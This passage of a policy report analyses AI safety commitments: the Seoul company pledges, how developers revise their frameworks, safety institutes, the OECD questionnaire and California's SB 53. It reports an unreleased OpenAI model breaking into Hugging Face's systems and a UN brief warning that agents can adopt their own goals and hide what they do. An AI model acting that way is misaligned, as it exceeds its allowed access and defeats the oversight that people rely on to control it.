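The second change, making the test harder but keeping the same threshold, is the hardest to spot because a harder test is usually an improvement. The same model now scores lower but is just as dangerous. The technical panel should run both tests on the same models and adjust the threshold to the new scores. If a model that reached the old threshold scores 40% on the new test, the new threshold can be no higher than 40%. A non-regression clause in the core could require this comparison for every change.

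Participants could also sign a core that refers to thresholds but leave the annex blank and postpone the numbers to a later meeting, as the ministers did at Seoul. Developers would have nothing to comply with until somebody filled in the annex. Adopting both layers on the same day would be safer, even if the first numbers are crude. The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50% cut in five chemicals and a freeze on three others, but from the start its parties had figures they could tighten.

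## How developers keep, revise and drop their own commitments

Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul spells out its promise in its own safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks. A company can therefore weaken its promise by rewriting its framework, while the text signed in Seoul stays the same.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

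Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

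The companies committed to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, sets out the rest of their commitments in eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Promise | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment, and before and during training | Whether assessment around training is "appropriate" |
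| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether a model has breached them | The thresholds, with some outside input |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Develop and deploy models only if the remaining risks stay below the thresholds | How large the remaining risks are |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | How much to invest |
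| VI | Assign responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | What is sufficient |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and framework | Whether they take part at all |

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise. "In the extreme", the companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

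The introduction also lists "current best practices", such as protecting unreleased models from theft and labelling AI-generated images. The list follows the eight promises that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, item by item and in the same order. People who negotiate company pledges evidently reuse agreed language too.

### How one company can weaken a shared promise

The signatories expected the science to change, so they agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach has to explain why in a public update, but it doesn't have to consult the other signatories or show that the new version is as strict. A developer can therefore weaken its promise while following the procedure agreed in Seoul. For example, a developer's framework might forbid releasing a model that can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. The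 developer could change the rule to forbid only models that can help an expert design a new weapon, explain the change, and then release a model that can help the graduate.

Companies can also change their commitments quickly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol get six months' notice of a proposed adjustment. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a period with no summit in the series that began at Bletchley.

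Developers can revise their commitments often without diluting them. In version 3.2, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. But a diplomat who compares only summit texts would miss both the improvements and the retreats.

### Who published a framework

The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early 2025 list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that ten of the 16 original signatories had published one, although xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, TII and Zhipu AI had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that joined three days before the summit, only Magic had a framework, and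 Nvidia published one later.

On 19 February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, announced that its tracker had found that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral AI, so publishing a document was not enough to pass.

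METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, all from Seoul signatories. In early 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counted Anthropic's policy and 11 similar ones, again a total of 12. More than a year after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework included in either count.

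METR also found that nine of the 12 frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three, which is roughly what paragraphs II and IV require. This count is generous, because METR recorded only whether a condition existed, not how precise it was.

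At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had yet to provide access. In May 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

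The most detailed study of compliance covers the older White House commitments, which seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a direct excerpt from the text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so the results describe disclosure up to that date and not current practice.

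| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 54% |
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone who steals them can use to run it. A zero could reflect poor security or good security that went undisclosed, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Some of them also develop few models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off.

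The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. They may have taken the commitments more seriously, but they also have more staff to write reports. Since nobody recorded what the companies did before they signed, the scores don't show how much the commitments changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

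The White House text also shows that a revision can broaden a promise. The July version covered models more powerful than anything on the market, including GPT-4, so it would have covered nothing from a company that never overtook GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so the next major model from a smaller company would count. The Biden administration obtained the commitments, and its successor rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo them. They were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

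### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and other developers used it as a model. It set levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain this promise.

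| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay a highly capable model if no competitor will soon have one | Weaker |
| Competitors | Start with strict safeguards, with an option to lower them if a rival is less careful | Start with looser ones and tighten them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead | Weaker |
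| Automated AI research | First new threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | First new threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress or, in 3.4, the replacement of all research staff | Weaker |
| Theft of models by states | Stronger security promised for later models | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry | Weaker |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic will keep them "equally or more robust" | Same or stronger |
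| Risk reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | An overall report every three to six months, covering some in-house models | Stronger |

The promise to keep current safeguards "equally or more robust" is a non-regression clause. Anthropic also has a softer one for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. The company will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records at least one goal as completed early, in October 2026. The goal was to develop a better method of finding ways around the company's own safeguards by January 2027.

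Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It decided against defining those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

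Its main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In July 2026 Anthropic still said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

Critics disagreed about how much the old promise had been worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He still preferred that the company drop its commitments openly rather than silently. In a second post, he called the new version of the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company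 can change it at any time.

Williams and Freund were less alarmed, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in the first version applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had already weakened the promise by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Few readers noticed the change to the footnote. Williams and Freund also pointed out that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean a costly pause.

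This defence would be more convincing if the company had changed only promises about the distant future. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for an entry-level researcher, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Similarly, in May 2025 the company activated a stricter security standard for the first time, and in the same month amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work that the old threshold would have required. Even so, it made both changes when a promise was about to become harder to keep.

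The new policy may also conflict with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic can now go ahead with a model even if it considers the risk from the whole industry high, provided it argues that its own model adds little to that risk and the board and the Trust approve. Under this rule, a developer could deploy a model above a threshold it once considered intolerable, which paragraph IV forbids. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and that it published its reasons as the text requires. That probably satisfies the wording, but it doesn't serve the purpose, because no developer has to stop if they all reason this way.

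Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which had reached version 3.0 by September 2025.

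| Clause | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: risks it tracks | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement | Narrower |
| OpenAI: competitors | No exception | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Weaker |
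| Google DeepMind: risks it tracks | Cyber attacks; biological weapons; autonomy; AI research | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Wider |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause on competitors. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also intended to remain more protective than the rival. Companies don't always revise in the same direction. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it said other company policies could deal with it, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk.

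The framework faced a serious test in 2026. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

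On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It said models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the change as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only a response to the break-in. It had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, told reporters that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements before proceeding.

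OpenAI also accepted a considerable computing overhead for the new monitoring, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20%. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September OpenAI classed Astra as critical and began a limited release. The threshold had delayed the model and restricted access to it but did not prevent its release, which is what the framework provides for.

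These measures are better evidence of commitment than a published promise, but they followed an embarrassing incident, and the same company might act differently in a year without one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company insists that the team remains. If the report is right, it bears on paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, which covers responsibilities and resources. The rewritten framework's clause on competitors needs checking, because stricter monitoring would be worth less if a rival's release could still justify relaxing it.

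### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers now make some of their commitments conditional on what other developers do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that such safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer has them.

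A definition can have the same effect without mentioning competitors. Meta sets its thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, in the wording that METR quotes. Once a competitor has released a model that can help make a particular weapon, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when other companies release dangerous models.

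A conditional promise can hold standards in place. If each of two developers keeps strict safeguards only while the other does, neither gains a lasting advantage by relaxing first, because its rival will follow. But if both start with loose safeguards and each promises to tighten them when the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a move from roughly the first arrangement to the second.

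The companies could avoid waiting for each other by agreeing that a stricter rule will start for all of them once a certain number have signed. The ozone treaty's Kigali Amendment worked this way, needing at least 20 ratifications to take effect.

Developers also have to know what their rivals are doing. Suppose five developers promise strict safeguards unless a rival relaxes its own, and each has a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has done so. The chance that none makes this mistake is 59% in the first year (0.9⁵) and 21% over three years. If better information cut each developer's annual risk of error to 1%, the three-year figure would be 86%. One mistake can undo all five commitments, because the developer that relaxes its safeguards by mistake gives the other four a genuine reason to relax theirs.

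Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more hopeful mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are cheap to copy, but it offers much less protection against a rival that saves money or time with weaker safeguards.

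A promise that depends on what rivals do is more likely to stabilise standards than to excuse lowering them if an outsider decides whether a rival has relaxed its safeguards, and if the company must restore its own when the rival does. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires a public announcement and sets a minimum of sorts, since OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, but OpenAI itself decides whether the rival has relaxed. Anthropic sets a firmer minimum by promising to keep its current safeguards whatever others do. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcomed this but feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

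### From New Delhi to the White House and Paris

The subjects of joint company promises also changed after Seoul. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made separate voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI, help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures. A company could keep these commitments and still release a model above its own risk threshold.

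In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. Their access partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company was "grading its own homework". It could also make conditional promises more reliable, since an evaluator could confirm that a developer's safeguards were still in place without passing its technical secrets to a rival.

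On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, along with 14 others. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Declaration, which promises shutdown mechanisms, six weeks after the accord. The table shows which Seoul signatories joined the accord or are listed as signatories in the copy of the declaration published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

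| Later texts signed | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Accord and Paris Declaration | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Accord only | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Paris Declaration only | Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Neither | 01.AI, Amazon, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, TII, Zhipu AI |

The accord was an American initiative, so it is weak evidence of what companies elsewhere intend. Still, 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories have joined neither text, including all those from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Not joining does not amount to withdrawing from the Seoul commitments, and four of the 11 (Amazon, G42, Magic and Naver) have published frameworks.

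Their absence matters most for the conditional promises. If Anthropic or OpenAI wants to know whether a Chinese competitor has kept its safeguards, neither later text provides a way to find out. The Seoul commitments help only a little, since they require each company to publish how it is carrying them out but do not assign anyone to check.

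## Institutions and reports that carry commitments between meetings

A summit promise lapses unless somebody writes it into the next text, but once a government has given a permanent institution staff, a budget and a task, the work continues until somebody stops it. For example, governments might promise to study whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, and give the job to an institute that has to publish results twice a year. Even if the next summit leaves the subject out, the institute will still publish its results, and a delegation that wants the subject back on the agenda can cite that year's findings instead of an old declaration.

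However, the government that runs an institute can change its task without consulting the other countries that made the promise. If a minister tells the staff to study energy use instead, the wording of the promise stays the same but nobody works on it, so comparing summit texts won't reveal the change.

### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit to test advanced models, do safety research and share what it learned with other governments. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The United States announced an institute of the same name the same month, inside its national standards agency, NIST. Other governments followed, and CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that each could largely decide what its institute should do.

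When France created its institute in January 2025, the minister responsible cited the priorities of the Seoul Declaration, according to Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA*. The declaration had therefore led to something more lasting than a summit text. But a later government could end the institute fairly easily, because it is a joint effort by existing agencies and has no legal identity of its own.

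During 2025, the British institute, the American one and their international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Comparing their publications from before and after is a rough way to test whether anything besides the names changed.

| Body | New name | Published work before | Published work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Tests of chemical and biological knowledge, cyber attacks, autonomous agents and safeguards (May 2024) | The same subjects, plus self-replication, persuasion and emotional reliance on AI (December 2025) |
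| American institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Pre-release tests of American models for biology, cyber attacks and software development (late 2024) | Comparison of Chinese and American models on performance, cost, security and censorship (September 2025) |
| International network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Trial tests for academic knowledge, invented facts and use of different languages (November 2024) | Guidance on how to run evaluations (2026) |

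The British institute kept testing for the dangers that governments had stressed at Bletchley, but the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias, which had been part of its original plan. The Bletchley participants had listed "bias mitigation" among the issues to address, so Britain stopped some of the institute's work on those issues without changing the declaration.

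The American mandate changed more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also told the centre to assess foreign models and help protect American companies from what he considered excessive regulation abroad. In its 2025 study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the leading American models tested to follow malicious instructions. That is useful safety information, but other governments can't use it to judge whether the next American model is safe to release, which the joint British and American tests of late 2024 were meant to assess. The centre also kept helping OpenAI and Anthropic find security flaws, so its published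 comparisons show only part of its work.

### The network's new task

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) started with ten members and a statement "affirming and building on" the Seoul annex. Members planned to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and said their testing work might include joint exercises and sharing results from national evaluations. All four of their aims included the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

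The UK government announced the network's new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which describes the network's purpose as measuring and evaluating "capabilities" and does not mention risk. Britain also became the network's coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the network's mandate changed as well as its name.

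The network's output only partly supports that reading. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for fairly ordinary abilities, so severe risks were not its main subject even under the old name. In mid-2026 the members completed their first guide for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability. An evaluator could use this advice to test a model for bioweapons knowledge or for customer service. Canada's institute also published a paper on what evaluators should disclose, which favours openness except for sensitive material such as test data on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The members were thus still considering severe risks, but the activities that UK AISI lists do not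 include new joint tests or shared national results, which would have supported the Seoul commitments more than general advice on method.

Later negotiators still found the network useful because they did not have to design a new body first. The participants in the Paris Declaration of November 2026 promised a common framework for evaluating models that draws on the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the Dutch government's list of signatories, so the other six have made no promise to contribute to the framework.

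### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also supported a regular report on what scientists know about advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. RTTNews' *First International AI Safety Report Published* (2025) reports that more than 30 countries, including China and the United States, mandated the first full edition. The International AI Safety Report (2026) followed on 3 February 2026, again involving more than 100 experts.

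According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), the British government commissions the report and the British institute houses its secretariat. The organisers added two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025 because the subject was moving too fast for one edition a year. The second found that the number of companies with policies for managing AI risks had more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody knew how well the policies worked in practice. Much of the increase probably came from companies meeting the Paris deadline for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, so the report was following up that promise after the summits had moved on to other subjects.

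Later summits gave the report less and less support. In the AI Seoul Summit annex, the leaders affirmed their intention to use assessments such as this one to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The Paris statement of February 2025 does not mention the report, although the first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety", so it can't have named the report. Publication continued anyway, because the British commission did not depend on a summit text.

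Timing an edition to appear before a summit doesn't ensure that delegates use it. The 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices develop biological weapons. A week later, the revised draft of the New Delhi declaration still did not contain the word "risk".

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report.

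| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 100, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | 40, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Publications | Yearly editions since 2025, plus updates | Yearly reports, plus briefs on urgent subjects |
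| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the UN (2026). The preliminary report went to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting with no power to regulate or enforce. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That standard makes the report's warnings harder to dismiss, but it may exclude newer dangers on which researchers don't yet agree.

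The panel responded quickly to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, publishing its first brief on 21 September, the day of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control but warned against treating the uncertainty as reassurance.

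The brief defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Negotiators could use this definition to make a vague promise more precise. Seven weeks after the brief, developers promised in the Paris Declaration to include ways of stopping their models, although there is no direct evidence that the brief influenced them.

UN officials and member states do not review or approve the AI panel's findings, so a government that dislikes a finding can't soften it before publication, but it can later say that it never accepted the finding. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. This gives them more chances to weaken a summary, but each of them has then agreed to its wording. To protect AI commitments, it might be better to keep the AI panel's report free of government approval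 and ask governments to endorse a few of its definitions separately.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks. The G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this in February 2025. Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers.

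The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions, covering risk testing, security, public reporting, internal responsibilities, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider benefits to society (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The counts in the following table come from the OECD's list of reports published by 30 November 2026. The list has one unnamed American entry in each round, which the table counts as Google. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* confirms that Google reported in the first round.

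| | First round (2025) | Second round (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations that reported in both rounds | 16 | 16 |
| From signatories of the Seoul company commitments | 5 | 5 |

Participation rose by 40%, but the number of Seoul signatories stayed the same, as Cohere joined and Amazon was absent. Newcomers included RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The OECD had opened the second version to smaller companies and to businesses that only use AI. Taking part may help these companies improve their practices, but a higher total does not mean that more frontier developers are reporting. Chinese developers cannot take part under the eligibility rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, which cover groups of countries that do not include China.

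More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them were on the list at the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those missing. Those missing can still submit a report because there is no final deadline.

Even the duty to report regularly is uncertain. Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations "must" complete the questionnaire every year and may lose their listing if they don't, but the launch announcement only invites them to update their reports annually. OpenAI's first report came out in April 2025 and its second is listed under the third quarter of 2026, more than a year later.

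Comparing answers over time is also difficult. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the first 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change or delete. Many answers did not distinguish current practices from plans, and few contained measurements. A developer could write that it "tests for serious risks" in both 2025 and 2026 even if it had halved its testing in between.

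The second version makes similar companies easier to compare by separating model developers from other users of AI. But its new questions also make answers harder to compare with earlier ones, because an answer may change when the question does. The OECD could keep ten or so questions fixed and ask for numbers, such as how many frontier models a company released that year and how many of them outsiders tested before release. It would also need to save the linked documents.

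The OECD checks that a company is eligible and has answered every question, but not whether the answers are true. It may remove a company that gives false information or acts contrary to its own report, though someone outside the OECD would usually have to discover the problem first.

### What could end them

| Body | What it depends on | What could end it or leave it with little to do |
|---|---|---|
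| National institutes | Government money, and access to models | A budget cut, new instructions or developers refusing access |
| Their network | Members' staff, with Britain as coordinator | Several members withdrawing |
| International AI Safety Report | A British commission and secretariat | Britain deciding not to commission another edition |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, and staff from UN bodies | The Assembly ending its mandate, or severe UN budget cuts |
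| OECD questionnaire | G7 support and voluntary answers | Large developers no longer reporting |

Three of these bodies depend on Britain. If a future government closed the AI Security Institute, the network would lose its coordinator and the International AI Safety Report would lose its secretariat. Other countries could take over, but they would need trained staff and money at short notice. The participants could prepare by sharing the costs now and naming a second institute to take over the secretariat if necessary.

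New institutes could reduce the dependence on Britain. Germany, which had no institute in the network at its launch, agreed in July 2026 that its AI Safety and Security Institute would cooperate more closely with its French counterpart. According to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026), the two countries specified no projects or funding.

More institutes would not solve the problem of access. The UN panel found that existing safety tools often rely on limited testing data that companies disclose, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. A developer that volunteers a model for testing can shorten the tests, withhold a version without safety filters or stop cooperating after an unfavourable result. An institute that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be tactful about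 what it publishes. Even with its budget and mandate intact, an institute could not check a promise if the developer refused to let it test the model.

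## Writing voluntary commitments into law

If developers can refuse to let an institute test their models, a legislature can make testing compulsory. It can turn any voluntary promise by companies into a legal duty. A summit host can't end that duty by leaving it out of a declaration. Ending it requires a new law, and if legislators can't agree on one, the existing law stays in force.

California's legislators openly based their frontier AI law on a voluntary practice. They found in its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislators included almost the same finding in their law.

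### Three ways to make a promise binding

A developer's framework might promise 400 hours of testing for biological risks before each release. How well a law protects that promise depends on which part of it the law makes mandatory.

| What the law requires | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Do 100 hours, or publish a framework that doesn't mention the test |
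| Follow its own published framework | Change the framework to 100 hours, then do 100 |
| Include specified content, such as 400 hours | Lobby the legislature or regulator for a lower number |

Requiring companies to publish a safety framework lets outsiders compare it with what the companies do. Requiring them to follow the framework stops them from quietly ignoring it, but they can still rewrite it unless the law also sets rules on its content. Those rules can go out of date, so legislators often leave the details to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish a framework and follow it, while the European Union goes further towards setting the content.

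### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning developers of such models that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

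These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The word "catastrophic" disappeared from the summit texts after Bletchley, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

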